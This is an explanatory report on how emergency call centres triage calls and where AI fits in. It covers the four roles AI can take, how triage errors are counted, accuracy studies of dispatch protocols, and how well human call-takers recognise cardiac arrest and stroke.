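# How AI should triage, escalate and defer on emergency voice calls

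## How an emergency call is handled, and how errors are counted

People who urgently need police, firefighters or an ambulance call 911 in North America, 112 across the European Union or 999 in the United Kingdom. The call reaches an emergency call centre, where a call-taker questions the caller and starts the response. Depending on the centre, either the call-taker or a colleague at another desk dispatches, which means choosing and sending the crews. Many American centres also answer a non-emergency line, an ordinary telephone number for noise complaints, lost property and other matters that can wait.

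The call-taker's central task is triage, which means deciding how urgent a call is and what response it needs. This is hard because the call-taker can't see the scene and depends on a caller who may be frightened, hurt, drunk or mistaken. Emergency call centres have begun using speech recognition software and language models that can hold a conversation, partly because they are short of staff. Some short-staffed centres now let AI handle their non-emergency calls, according to Iowa Public Radio's *How AI is lifting the burden on emergency call centers* (2026).

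### From the first ring to the crew at the door

In a hypothetical call, a woman rings 911 at two in the morning from a rented holiday cottage. Her husband got up for a glass of water, and she heard him fall.

Under a common American standard, centres should answer 90% of emergency calls within 15 seconds. A centre that misses this target because it is short of staff cannot recover quickly. In the Los Angeles Police Department's *Improving 9-1-1 Call Response Times* (2025), the department expected the 45 call-takers it had hired that year to be fully qualified only by October 2026. A caller who gives up and redials may lose her place in the queue, and she creates an abandoned call that staff ought to return. In Britain, an operator first asks which service the caller wants and then connects the call, so a caller who asks for the police when someone has stopped breathing is first connected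 to the wrong control room.

The call-taker next asks for the location, though many centres ask for it first, because a crew with an address can set off even if the line goes dead. A landline usually comes with a registered address, but a mobile phone sends only an estimated position, which may fall on the house next door and often gives no floor. The woman in the cottage does not know the address, but she knows the name on the booking and thinks the road is Mill Lane. If the call-taker does not ask which village, the ambulance may drive to another Mill Lane and not reach her husband, however well the rest of the call is handled.

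The call-taker then has to identify the type of problem from the caller's description of what they saw or what they fear. "My husband's had a fall" naturally leads to questions about how far he fell, what he landed on and whether he is bleeding. If he fell because his heart stopped, those are the wrong questions, and each one wastes seconds. A wrong label at this point is hard to correct because the later questions depend on it.

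A few key questions separate the dangerous cases from the rest. For a collapse, they are whether the patient is awake and whether he is breathing normally. Many centres use a dispatch protocol, a written set of questions and rules that turns the caller's answers into a priority and a response. Errors occur when the call-taker skips a question, asks a leading one ("he's breathing, isn't he?") or takes a vague reply for a yes. The caller can also be wrong. For example, a woman standing in a dark doorway may report that her husband is snoring when the noise is the gasping that sometimes follows a cardiac arrest.

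The call-taker uses the caller's answers to set a priority, which determines whether the crew drives with lights and sirens and whether it includes paramedics. The call-taker may apply the wrong rule to correct answers, or the rule may suit the patient poorly. A correct priority can also become wrong minutes later if the patient gets worse and nobody revises it.

A dispatcher can send a crew before the call-taker has finished asking questions. In many centres the dispatcher reads the call-taker's notes as they appear on a shared screen and sends the nearest suitable crew once there is an address and a rough idea of the problem. There may be no free crew, or the nearest one may lack the right skills or equipment. A dispatcher can also merge two incidents into one, for example when two callers a street apart each report a car crash.

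While the crew is on its way, the call-taker gives pre-arrival instructions, which are first-aid or safety directions such as pushing hard on the middle of the patient's chest, pressing a towel on a wound, or getting everyone out of the house. The call-taker may give these late, not at all, or for the wrong problem. Some callers cannot follow them because they are too frail to kneel or cannot roll the patient onto his back. A call-taker who hangs up too soon will not hear if the patient stops breathing.

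### Four roles for AI

An AI can enter this sequence in four ways, and they differ in how much stands between its mistake and the caller.

AI can answer calls itself, questioning the caller and then either settling the matter or transferring the caller to a person. Centres mostly do this on the non-emergency line. *Celebrating the Professionals Who Answer the Call* (Roth, 2026) describes AI tools that help to triage non-emergency calls in Fairfax County, Virginia, where such calls make up about half of the total. Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) reported that a regional centre planned a phased start. The caller's safety depends directly on the AI from the start of the call until a person takes over. Using AI on the non-emergency line lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, because some people call that line with a real emergency.

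AI can screen calls when staff are busy. New Orleans, for instance, uses it on some duplicate calls about vehicle crashes when no call-taker is free, according to TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026). Here too the caller's safety depends directly on the AI, but a fair judgement of screening has to compare it with leaving the call unanswered. The main danger is that the AI closes a call as a duplicate when the caller was reporting a different crash, or a second injured person in the same one. If that caller had stayed in the queue, they would eventually have reached a human.

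AI can listen while a call-taker runs the call, and transcribe, translate or prompt. Seattle's fire department has used AI on live medical calls since 2023, according to FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026). EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026) reported that the department did so for more than two years without telling the public. The call-taker still hears the caller and decides what to do. If the AI misses something, the call-taker is no worse off than without it, unless they have come to rely on its prompts. A false prompt can distract or mislead them. When the AI translates, though, a call-taker who does not speak the caller's language cannot check its output, so a mistranslated "he can't breathe" puts the caller at nearly as much risk as if the AI had answered alone.

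AI can also review finished calls. Supervisors have time to replay only some of a centre's recordings, but software can check them all and pick out those where a call-taker skipped a question or set a doubtful priority. Nobody's immediate safety depends on the result, though faulty scores could still cause harm over time if a centre used them to retrain its staff.

Official descriptions tend to blur these differences. *How Is AI Being Integrated into Emergency Communications Centers (ECCs)?* (2025), from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity and infrastructure agency, calls AI a decision-support tool, which is accurate for live transcription. A fact sheet from NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, uses the same phrase but also describes AI "automating initial detection and triage". If the software does the first triage and no person looks at the result, the software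 has made the decision itself.

### How widely centres use it

In the United States, 42% of 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI, according to the most recent figure (Carey, *Survey*, 3 December 2026). It comes from "State of AI in Public Safety", a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. Respondents wanted AI to start with routine tasks such as call transcription, non-emergency calls and translation, and broadly agreed that it will never replace human public safety workers.

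The 42% includes centres that are still comparing products as well as those whose callers regularly talk to an AI, so the share with AI on live calls may be much smaller. The headline counts centres, but the 740 respondents are individuals, and several may work at the same centre. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about four percentage points, but it is unclear who recruited these respondents and how. People who answer questions about AI may well work at centres that are already discussing it. The figure is good evidence that interest in AI is widespread, but it doesn't reliably show how many callers speak to one.

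A survey by the vendor PowerDMS, *AI in Public Safety* (June 2026), found that 22.8% of 1,975 professionals had used AI to support operations, and that half of the agencies using it had no formal policy. The two surveys' percentages cannot be read as a trend, because PowerDMS asked a different question and also surveyed police, corrections and fire staff.

The respondents' list of routine tasks also fits poorly with the four roles. Transcription leaves the call-taker in charge, but translation can leave the call-taker dependent on the AI, and handling non-emergency calls can mean that the AI answers alone. A life may occasionally depend on a task that is routine on most days. No national rule defines which tasks count as routine, and NTIA lists the lack of national standards among the obstacles to adopting AI in American centres.

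### Triage, escalate, defer

Triaging a call means deciding how urgent it is and what response it needs. Escalating means raising the call's priority, or sending it to someone who can do more, without waiting for certainty. Deferring means leaving the decision to a call-taker, a clinician or a protocol.

Suppose a man rings the non-emergency line and an AI answers. Another driver has reversed into his parked van, and he wants a report for the insurer. The AI triages the call as a matter for the next working day. Then he mentions that his wife was in the passenger seat and has become very sleepy. She could have hit her head and be bleeding inside the skull, or she could be tired from a night shift. The AI does not know which, so it escalates: it raises the priority and transfers him to a call-taker at once, without asking its remaining questions. The call-taker speaks to the wife, learns that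 she didn't hit anything and has been awake for twenty hours, and lowers the priority. The AI defers if it accepts that decision and does nothing further.

Escalating and deferring are different, though they often happen together and are easily confused. An AI could escalate without deferring by alerting an ambulance crew before any person had agreed. It could also defer without escalating, by accepting a call-taker's low priority for a call that it had rated as dangerous. Deferring in this way can leave a patient without help, even though it seems modest.

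### Counting the errors

A triage decision can give a call a lower priority than it needed (under-triage) or a higher one (over-triage). Under-triage makes the patient wait. Over-triage sends a crew urgently to someone who could have waited, while the next patient gets an ambulance from further away.

The table sorts 1,000 invented calls, of which 50 are true emergencies.

| | True emergency | No emergency | All calls |
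|---|---|---|---|
| High priority | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Low priority | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| All calls | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true emergencies that the triage recognises, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-emergency calls that it recognises as non-emergencies, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of calls given high priority that are true emergencies, here 40 of 135, or about 30%.

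Any one of those numbers alone gives a poor picture of the 1,000 calls. Seven in ten high-priority calls were false alarms despite a specificity of 90%, because calls without an emergency are so much more numerous. This effect grows stronger as emergencies become rarer. On a quieter line with 10 emergencies in 1,000 calls, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 8 true alerts and 99 false ones, and the positive predictive value would drop to about 7%. A positive predictive value measured on an emergency line therefore does not carry over to a non-emergency line, even if the software has the same sensitivity and specificity on both.

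Under-triage rates also need checking, because researchers divide by different totals. The 10 missed emergencies can correctly be reported as 20% of all emergencies, 1.2% of the low-priority calls or 1% of all calls. A vendor might prefer the 1% figure, but the patients concerned would care about the 20%. Over-triage can likewise be reported as 10% of the calls without an emergency or 70% of the high-priority calls. Most real protocols have more than two levels, which complicates the count further, because placing a call one level too low is a different error from placing it at the lowest level.

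Counting errors requires knowing which calls were true emergencies. To determine this, researchers compare the triage decision with a reference standard, which is a later finding such as the crew's assessment on arrival or an entry in a register of cardiac arrests. The reference standard is never perfect. A patient can get worse before the crew arrives, which makes a sound decision look like a miss, or recover, which makes it look like a false alarm.

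Missed emergencies are harder to count when the centre sent nobody, because no crew was there to find them. Suppose that this happened with 6 of the 10 missed emergencies in the table. The records would then show 44 emergencies, of which the triage caught 40, so its sensitivity would appear to be 91% when it was actually 80%. To find the other six, the centre would have to ring callers back or match its calls against hospital and death records.

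## How dispatch protocols sort calls, and how often they are wrong

Most centres that take medical calls use one of two kinds of dispatch protocol. With the Medical Priority Dispatch System, common in English-speaking countries, the call-taker reads scripted questions and the answers determine a code. With criteria-based dispatch, common in the Nordic countries and some other parts of Europe, the call-taker has a list of warning signs for each level of urgency and decides what to ask.

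An invented call shows how they differ. A woman rings because her 58-year-old father has had chest pain since breakfast. He is awake, breathing normally, and annoyed that she is ringing.

### A script that ends in a code

Under the Medical Priority Dispatch System, the call-taker first asks the daughter exactly what happened, then whether her father is conscious and whether he is breathing. *Predictors of recognition of out of hospital cardiac arrest* explains that in England, if she answers no to both, the call-taker assigns a cardiac arrest code and the ambulance service sends its highest level of response.

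Here both answers are yes, so the call-taker picks the main complaint from a numbered list of more than thirty. For chest pain, which is number 10, the call-taker asks about signs that make a heart attack more likely. *Lumping disparate emergency dispatch priority levels together creates an assumption error* (Scott, Clawson and colleagues, 2025) lists several: the patient is not alert, is clammy, is changing colour, struggles to speak between breaths, or has had angina or a heart attack before. The daughter reports none of them.

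Her answers produce the code 10-C-3. The 10 stands for the complaint, and the letter gives the severity, from A for minor to E for immediately life-threatening. The 3 gives the reason for that level, here that a patient aged 35 or over is breathing normally. The standard response is a single ambulance, driven without lights and sirens, with an advanced crew who can assess the heart thoroughly. If the daughter had said that her father was clammy, the code would have begun 10-D and the crew would have used lights and sirens.

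Each centre decides what to send for a given code. The province of Quebec, for example, uses the system's codes but assigns its own priorities to them. In *Performance measures of the medical priority dispatch system*, Nicoletta, Robitaille-Fortin and colleagues (2025) studied the region around Quebec City. All 11,183 chest-pain dispatches in their data had a priority that they classed as urgent. The same answers could therefore bring the father a faster ambulance in one city than in another.

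### Criteria that a trained person applies

Criteria-based dispatch comes from King County, Washington, which includes Seattle. The county wrote its own guidelines in 1989 instead of buying an existing protocol, according to its *Emergency Medical Dispatch (EMD) Program*. Its planners wanted to match the crew's skill and its driving speed separately to the patient's need.

King County EMS's *Criteria Based Dispatch* (2004) requires the call-taker to ask a few opening questions to get the address, phone number and main complaint, and to check for cardiac arrest. The call-taker then turns to the card for that complaint and checks the criteria, starting with the most urgent level. One match at that level is enough to send paramedics with lights and sirens. If nothing matches, the call-taker checks the criteria for a basic crew with lights and sirens, then for a basic crew without them, and finally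 for a nurse's telephone line. The card's suggested questions are optional, and if the caller volunteers information that meets a criterion, the call-taker should dispatch at once.

Norway's national index follows the same idea, with 39 chapters that each list red, yellow and green criteria. In the chest-pain chapter, as described in *Acute chest pain* (Burman, Zakariassen and Hunskaar, 2011), chest pain with breathing difficulties is red, and the ambulance and the doctor on call are alerted together. If the pain is not particularly strong and the patient feels fine, the call is yellow, and the doctor on call examines the patient when available.

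A Norwegian nurse who took the daughter's call could ask how strong the pain is and what her father looks like, or ask to speak to him. If he complains in full sentences that it is only a bit sore, yellow is a defensible choice. If he is playing down crushing pain because he hates fuss, the nurse has to notice this without the help of a scripted question. Other criteria lists leave less room for judgement. Under Washington State's *Recommended Dispatch Protocols for Suspected Acute Coronary Syndrome (ACS)*, chest discomfort in a patient aged 35 or over is enough to send an advanced crew.

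With a script, call-takers ask every caller the same questions, and a supervisor can check afterwards whether they did. A script is also easier for software to follow. Criteria save time when the caller starts with the decisive fact, but they require more of the call-taker. The Swiss canton of Vaud, for example, employs only nurses and paramedics with at least five years in the field as call-takers. Sweden also uses criteria, but it accepts people with no medical education and trains them for six months.

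### How often the priority is wrong

Bohm and Kurland (2018), in *The accuracy of medical dispatch*, found 18 studies published from 2012 to 2017 that measured accuracy. They rated the overall evidence as low to very low, largely because most of the studies looked back through old records. They could not pool the results because the studies covered different conditions and used the same terms for different calculations. Sending too much help does not necessarily keep patients safe. In one of their examples, a Dutch helicopter service had an over-triage rate of 44% and still had an under-triage rate of 20%.

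Simulated calls avoid some of the trouble with old records, because the researchers know the right answer in advance. *A comparison of two emergency medical dispatch protocols with respect to accuracy* (Torlén, Kurland and colleagues, 2017) tested the Medical Index, the criteria-based protocol that most of Sweden used, against RETTS-A, a prototype adapted from a hospital triage scale. Eight experts first agreed on the correct priority for each of 26 cases drawn from real recordings. People trained to play patients then rang 53 call-takers, who each handled 13 cases with one protocol and 13 with the other, in random order. The analysis covered 1,293 calls.

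| | Medical Index | RETTS-A |
|---|---|---|
| Correct priority | 54.0% | 48.0% |
| Sensitivity for the top priority | 82.6% | 54.0% |
| Priority too high | 37.9% | 28.6% |
| Priority too low | 6.3% | 23.4% |

The Medical Index looks clearly safer, but the comparison favored it because all the call-takers had trained on it, whereas they knew RETTS-A only from reading material and a half-hour session. RETTS-A also has four levels to the Medical Index's three, so a call-taker has more chances to choose the wrong one. When Torlén and colleagues merged the top two levels of RETTS-A, its share of correct priorities rose to 66%, higher than the Medical Index's, and its sensitivity for the merged level was 78.9%.

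The experiment cannot show whether scripted protocols work better than criteria-based ones, since neither protocol was the Medical Priority Dispatch System. More usefully, it found that experienced call-takers using a protocol they knew chose the wrong priority for nearly half of the cases. Changes in the patients' conditions cannot explain those errors, because the cases stayed the same between the call and the scoring. Some errors probably came from questions that nobody asked, since callers gave further details only on request, while the experts read each case in full.

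Studies of real calls compare the priority given to each call with what the ambulance crew found. *Prehospital triage accuracy in a criteria based dispatch centre* (Dami, Golay and colleagues, 2015) covers a year of calls in Vaud. *Symptom-Based Dispatching in an Emergency Medical Communication Centre* (Larribau, Chappuis and colleagues, 2020) covers five and a half years in Geneva, where the call-taker picks one of 53 symptoms and then a level of urgency. *Differences between the dispatch priority assessments of emergency medical dispatchers* (Salminen, Kaartinen and colleagues, 2023) examines a Finnish system in which software generates the priority from the answers.

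In the table, over-triage is the share of urgent dispatches that the crew's findings did not justify, and under-triage is the share of lower-priority dispatches that proved urgent.

| Study and protocol | Dispatches | Truly urgent | Sensitivity | Specificity | Over-triage | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dami and colleagues, criteria-based | 27,886 | 14% | 86% | 48% | 78% | 4.6% |
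| Larribau and colleagues, symptom-based | 148,979 | 21% | 87.5% | 47% | 69% | 6.6% |
| Salminen and colleagues, computer-generated | 6,416 | 13% | 85% | 71% | 71% | 3% |
| Nicoletta and colleagues, scripted, local priorities | 96,099 | 20% | 94.5% | 25% | 76% | 5.4% |

In all four places, about 70% or more of urgent dispatches went to patients who did not need one by the study's own test. The under-triage rates look reassuringly low mainly because of their denominator. In Vaud, the 4.6% represents 561 patients, who were 14% of everyone in a serious condition. Most of the 561 were at the mildest serious grade, and the centre sent lights and sirens to 98% of the patients who died. Some places miss a much larger share of serious cases. *The triage performance of emergency medical dispatch prioritisation* reports a sensitivity of only 53.7% in South Africa's Western Cape.

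The totals also don't show which patients are missed. Nilsbakken, Wisborg and colleagues (2025), in *EMCC dispatch priority for trauma patients in Norway*, linked dispatch records in the Oslo area to a national injury registry. Among severely injured patients, women had 81% higher odds than men of getting too low a priority, after allowing for age and type of accident. Half of the under-triaged patients had had a low-energy fall, such as from standing height, and most of those were over 66. A criterion based on how violent the accident was will tend to miss serious injuries from these falls, such as bleeding inside the skull of an old woman who trips on a rug.

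Some over-triage has little to do with the interview. In Vaud, 23% of over-triage came from calls about people in public places, because the police required lights and sirens for such calls, regardless of what the caller described. The canton has since dropped the rule. Doctors already with the patient requested another 247 of the unjustified urgent dispatches.

Positive predictive value falls as emergencies become rarer, so Finland's figures in the table don't show that it sorts calls best. Bohm and Kurland's review includes a study of 211,473 dispatches in Perth, Australia, which found a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 49%, similar to Geneva's figures. But only 3.3% of the Perth patients counted as time-critical, against 21% in Geneva, so 94% of Perth's urgent dispatches were over-triage, compared with 69% of Geneva's. *A classification model for the telephonic triage of low acuity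 abdominal complaints* gives a worldwide over-triage range of 23.4% to 78%, which excludes Perth's rate and is little help in judging which centres sort calls well.

The Quebec data allow a fairer comparison because Nicoletta and colleagues sorted the same calls, with the same answers from callers, in two ways. The province's own priorities had a sensitivity of 94.5% and a specificity of 25.0%. Using the letters in the standard codes instead, with C, D and E treated as urgent, lowered sensitivity to 90.0% and raised specificity to 32.6%.

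The area under the curve measures how well each way separated urgent patients from stable ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen urgent patient had a higher priority than a randomly chosen stable one, with ties counting as half. Random sorting would score 0.5 and perfect sorting would score 1. Geneva's system scored 0.75. The two ways both scored 0.70, so changing the response attached to a code mostly exchanges one kind of error for the other. The same thing happened when a committee revised Quebec's priorities in June 2023, raising 102 codes and lowering 24. Sensitivity rose from 94.4% in 2022 to 95.5% in 2023, while specificity fell from 25.6% to 22.6%.

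To reduce both kinds of error at once, a centre must get better information from callers or make better use of what it gets. Geneva's centre had written detailed protocols for 11 of its 53 symptoms, and sensitivity was higher for those 11 (94.6%) than for the rest (83.6%). But those 11 also had more than twice the share of serious cases, which are probably easier to recognise, so Larribau and colleagues did not credit the protocols with the difference.

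### The dispute over what counts as over-triage

The Quebec study drew a quick reply from Scott and colleagues at the International Academies of Emergency Dispatch, which maintains the Medical Priority Dispatch System. One of them, Jeff Clawson, invented the protocol, and they all have an obvious interest in its reputation. Their letter contains no new data, and five of the eight studies they cite in support share an author with it. The Quebec team has ties too, since one of its listed affiliations is a paramedics' cooperative whose members drive the ambulances, but neither group's ties settle who is right.

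Quebec sorts emergency calls into five priorities. P0 is for immediate threats to life such as cardiac arrest, P1 is for emergencies such as a stroke, and P3 is for patients who need timely care but seem stable. P4 and P7 cover everything less pressing. Nicoletta and colleagues classed P0, P1 and P3 as urgent, and counted a dispatch as over-triage if the crew found the patient stable and drove to hospital normally.

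Scott and colleagues object that this lumps together levels with different purposes. They also object to the test itself, arguing that a 58-year-old with chest pain needs prompt assessment by an advanced crew, so sending one is not a mistake even if the findings are reassuring. They compare the call-taker to an emergency department triage nurse, who cannot send people home after only a first look.

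The objection to lumping is partly right. P3 accounts for more than half of the dispatches the study called over-triage, and crews on P3 calls can choose whether to use lights and sirens. A similar objection applies to the comparison with the standard codes, which treats level C as urgent even though the usual response to the father's 10-C-3 is an ambulance in normal traffic.

But over-triage remains high even when the levels are separated. Crews found 85.9% of P3 patients stable, but also 67.5% of P1 patients and 51% of P0 patients. Without P3, over-triage was still 66.2%. Similarly, in Finland, 45% of dispatches at the highest priority proved non-urgent. Neither side mentions that the 66.2% doesn't follow the formula printed in the study's methods. It is the share of urgent dispatches that went to stable patients, whereas the formula gives the share of stable patients who got an urgent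 dispatch. By that formula, the figure without P3 would be about 58%, still more than half.

Chest pain is a weaker example than Scott and colleagues suppose. The Quebec criteria list chest pain in a patient over 35 as a sign of potential instability, and the study counted such patients as urgent. If crews applied the criteria as written, the father's dispatch would not have counted as over-triage while his pain lasted. Even so, 70% of the chest-pain dispatches ended in a normal drive to hospital. Some patients may have been under 35 or no longer in pain when the crew arrived, and some crews may have used their own judgement instead of the list.

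The argument about risk is the strongest part of the letter. *More emergency patients presenting with chest pain* reports that in Denmark, 10.4% of patients taken to hospital by ambulance after a top-priority call for chest pain turned out to have had a heart attack. Nobody can reliably identify those patients by telephone, so sending a fast ambulance to everyone in the group may be sensible. If so, the dispatches to patients who had not had a heart attack are not errors by the call-taker.

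They still tie up crews, however, and driving with lights and sirens raises the risk of a crash. The Quebec figures are best read as a measure of the burden created by the province's caution, rather than of how often its call-takers made mistakes. The letter gives no evidence that this burden is reasonable. Scott and colleagues do suggest that Quebec attach more than five kinds of response to the hundreds of codes available.

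### Why a crew's finding is an imperfect reference standard

All of these results depend on the crew's assessment, and a patient's condition can change before the crew arrives. In the Swiss studies, changes after arrival also affect the results, because crews record the patient's worst condition at any point in the mission. A patient who deteriorates in the ambulance therefore counts as under-triaged, even if no one could have predicted it from the call.

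A crew's assessment can also be wrong, or can measure something different from what the dispatcher was judging. Someone having a heart attack, for example, may have normal blood pressure and look stable. Hospital diagnoses would catch more of these cases, but Dami and colleagues avoided them because the patient's condition changes further with time and treatment before a doctor makes the diagnosis. Burman and colleagues judged only 26% of Norwegian patients with top-priority chest pain to be in a life-threatening condition, yet 76% went into hospital. The over-triage rate was therefore about three quarters if top priority is meant only for life-threatening conditions, and about one quarter if it is meant for anyone who needs a hospital.

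The crew normally knows the priority before it sees the patient, which may influence its judgement. In Finland the scoring rules also used the dispatch priority. The paramedic's own rating took precedence, but otherwise a death counted as urgent only if the dispatch had been urgent. Many of the patients whose deaths counted as non-urgent had presumably been dead for a long time when the caller found them, but such a rule can also hide the most serious error, in which a patient who needs an urgent response is given a lower priority and dies.

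The choice of cut-off can matter more than any of this. Swiss crews grade patients from 0 (unharmed) to 7 (dead), and Dami and colleagues counted grade 4 and above as needing lights and sirens. Grade 3, which broadly means that the patient needs hospital but is not in danger of dying, was by far the most common grade, given to 15,208 of the 27,886 patients. Lowering the cut-off to grade 3 would reduce over-triage in Vaud from 78% to 34% and raise under-triage from 4.6% to 72%. A company could therefore make its AI look much better on one kind of error by choosing a different cut-off, though few people would argue for sirens at grade 3.

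Researchers can reduce these problems, though not remove them, by recording the patient's condition when the crew arrives, having the record graded by someone who does not know the call's priority, and publishing results for more than one cut-off. They also have to account for patients with no grade. Larribau and colleagues left out 34,915 assessments that crews had not graded, most of them apparently not serious, so Geneva's true over-triage may be higher than 69%.

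### Why dispatch has no agreed error rate

In trauma care, the American College of Surgeons has recommended targets of 5% to 10% under-triage and 30% to 50% over-triage when crews in the field decide where to take injured patients, according to Dami and colleagues, who cite its 2006 guidance. That decision is narrower than a dispatcher's. The patients all have injuries, the crew has examined them, and the hospital can later grade the injuries on a standard scale.

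Dispatchers handle everything from nosebleeds to drownings, and an urgent response varies by place. In Vaud it can include an emergency physician, while the Quebec region relies on crews with basic training. When 31 experts met in 2004 to set standards for ambulance research, they could not agree on acceptable rates of over- and under-triage. Bohm and Kurland thought researchers would first have to agree on how to report accuracy.

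An acceptable error rate should reflect how much harm each error does, but for most conditions nobody has measured this. Dami and colleagues noted in 2015 that no study had shown dispatch under-triage to worsen patients' outcomes, and that the evidence for a benefit from prioritising ambulances was weak outside cardiac arrest. This lack of evidence does not prove that delay is harmless, but it does mean that a centre that adopts a figure such as 5% is making a choice about risk and resources, which it should be ready to defend to the public.

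Borrowing the trauma target would not help much, because whether a service meets it can depend on the denominator. Vaud's under-triage meets the target when measured as a share of lower-priority dispatches (4.6%), but not as a share of seriously ill patients (14%). Nilsbakken and colleagues used the second kind of denominator for the Oslo area and reported under-triage of 15% and over-triage of 89%. The Swiss method would give 47% under-triage and 62% over-triage for the same patients.

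### Police and fire calls

Police and fire protocols depend on different facts. A police call-taker needs to know whether the crime is still happening, whether anyone has a weapon, where the suspect went and whether the caller can talk safely. On a fire call, the main questions are what is burning, whether anyone is inside and what the fire could spread to. The publisher of the Medical Priority Dispatch System sells scripted protocols for both services.

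Police and fire calls are harder to score than medical ones. A burglary call may have deserved the highest priority even if the burglar had gone by the time officers arrived, and police have no common severity scale like the one Swiss crews use. All 18 studies in Bohm and Kurland's review concern medical dispatch, and comparable measurements for police and fire are scarce, so a centre has little basis for assuming that medical error rates hold for its other calls.

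## What human call-takers recognise and what they miss

An AI call handler should be compared with the people who would otherwise take the call. Most research on how well human call-takers recognise emergencies concerns cardiac arrest. Cardiac arrests are easier to study than most conditions because ambulance crews can confirm them and many services keep a register of them.

### Cardiac arrest

Call-takers recognise about four in five cardiac arrests. *Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Juul Grabmayr, Dicker and colleagues, 2024), a review of 62 studies, cites an earlier pooled figure of 79%, with individual results from 46% to 98%. A newer review, *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, puts the share missed at up to 25%, but at the low end of the earlier range call-takers missed 54%.

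In 2014, Copenhagen's call-takers recognised 72.5% of the 918 cardiac arrests among 108,607 emergency calls, taking a median of 54 seconds. Their specificity was 98.8%, but only a third of the arrests they suspected were real. In the city's later trial of AI alerts, call-takers working without the alerts recognised 77.5% of arrests. Swedish call-takers took a median of 94 seconds and recognised only a quarter of arrests within the first minute.

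Some of the variation comes from how researchers count. Sixteen of the studies that Juul Grabmayr and colleagues reviewed left out calls from people who were not with the patient, and call-takers find arrests harder to recognise in those calls. Most studies of protocols also reported the share of arrests recognised but not the false alarms. One team calculated that if call-takers asked only whether the patient was conscious, and not about breathing, they would catch every arrest instead of 90%, but would treat three times as many other patients as arrests.

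Asking whether the patient is breathing causes most of the misses. In 30% to 60% of cardiac arrests, the brainstem triggers slow, irregular gasps, called agonal breathing, which can continue for several minutes after the heart stops. The gasps move no useful amount of air, but a caller who sees the chest heave may say that the patient is breathing. If the call-taker accepts that answer, nobody starts chest compressions. *Experiences and perceptions of lay bystanders responding to out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* describes relatives who were also misled when the patient moved briefly or looked as if he was resting.

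Few callers say outright that someone is in cardiac arrest. In Białystok, Poland, according to *Cluster Analysis as a Statistical Method for Planning the Optimal Placement*, callers reported that the patient wasn't breathing in 42% of calls for cardiac arrest patients. They reported someone unconscious but breathing in another 18%, and breathlessness in 11%. Some of those patients may still have had a heartbeat when the call began.

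Good call-takers listen to more than a caller's yes or no. Perera, Riou and colleagues (2025), in *How likely is the patient to be in cardiac arrest?*, listened to 375 calls in Western Australia that call-takers had treated as arrests from the opening questions. In 32 of them the caller had said at some point that the patient was breathing, and 22 of those patients were in arrest. Most of these callers had also contradicted themselves, for example by saying that the patient was barely breathing. When callers were unsure about the breathing, 77% of the patients were in arrest. Because call-takers had already judged all these calls to be arrests, the figures don't show how often, among all calls, a patient is in arrest when the caller says "yes, he's breathing". They do show that software which records only a yes or no would discard words that experienced call-takers use.

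A recognition rate also counts every missed arrest equally, although some patients have a better chance of survival than others. Patients who gasp are more likely to survive than those who don't, and so are those whose callers describe a seizure, yet call-takers recognise both groups less often. When the caller says the patient is dead, call-takers recognise the arrest more often, but the patient is less likely to survive. An AI that mainly caught the obvious cases could therefore match the human rate of 79% and still save fewer people.

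### Stroke

Call-takers generally recognise stroke, in which a blocked or burst blood vessel damages part of the brain, less well than cardiac arrest. Almutairi, Wirawan and colleagues (2025) quote figures for Britain and Copenhagen in *Methods for improving the identification of acute stroke during ambulance calls*. In *Telephone triage and dispatch of ambulances to patients*, Jamtli, Hov and colleagues (2024) measured recognition in Oslo, where nurses and paramedics answer the calls.

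| Place | Strokes recognised | Suspected strokes that were real |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 51.5% | 12.8% |
| Copenhagen | 66% | 30% |
| Oslo | 77% | 16% |

*Associations between emergency call stroke triage and pre-hospital delay, primary hospital admission* found that call-takers recognised stroke in 74.6% of 3,546 patients in Denmark who had blocked vessels and rang within three hours of their first symptoms. This sample favours a high recognition rate because it excludes late callers and bleeding strokes. In Oslo, bleeding strokes made up 25% of missed strokes but only 12% of recognised ones.

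Call-takers are best at recognising strokes with the signs that public campaigns teach: a drooping face, a weak arm and slurred speech. Those signs, or weakness in a leg, accounted for 87% of the strokes that Oslo's call-takers recognised. *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, 2026) examined 831 stroke patients in Bergen and found that 81% had rung within a day and received an urgent ambulance. Of the factors tested, only trouble with speech was associated with this outcome, perhaps because a call-taker can sometimes hear it. Strokes are harder to spot when a caller finds someone on the floor and reports a fall.

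Call-takers miss many strokes even when they can see the patient. In the Danish study *LiVE-STROKE*, call-takers examined patients through the caller's phone camera and afterwards did not suspect a stroke in 63 of the 136 patients who had one. Ten of the 63 had brief strokes, whose symptoms clear up by themselves and may have faded before the camera was on.

When Oslo call-takers missed a stroke, patients took a median of 11 minutes longer to reach care, even though just over half of them had received a top-priority ambulance for some other suspected problem. Much of the extra time passed at the scene, where crews spent about 29 minutes instead of 24. A crew sent to a fall probably takes longer to suspect a stroke. An AI that identifies the wrong problem can therefore delay treatment even if it assigns the right priority.

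### Whether a nurse improves the decision

Adding a nurse should help if medical knowledge is the main thing call-takers lack. Swedish call-takers need no medical education but can ask a nurse to join a call or advise by chat, and the nurse then becomes responsible for the priority. *A registry-based observational study comparing emergency calls assessed by emergency medical dispatchers* (Torlén Wennlund, Kurland and colleagues, 2022) compared 25,025 calls from 2015 with the ambulance crews' first assessments. The priority could be compared for 23,503 of those calls.

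| | Call-taker alone | With a nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Calls compared | 22,345 | 1,158 |
| Same priority as the crew's | 50.7% | 41.5% |
| Priority too high | 26.4% | 26.4% |
| Priority too low | 22.9% | 32.0% |
| Sensitivity for the most urgent patients | 54.6% | 29.6% |
| Specificity for the most urgent patients | 67.3% | 84.8% |

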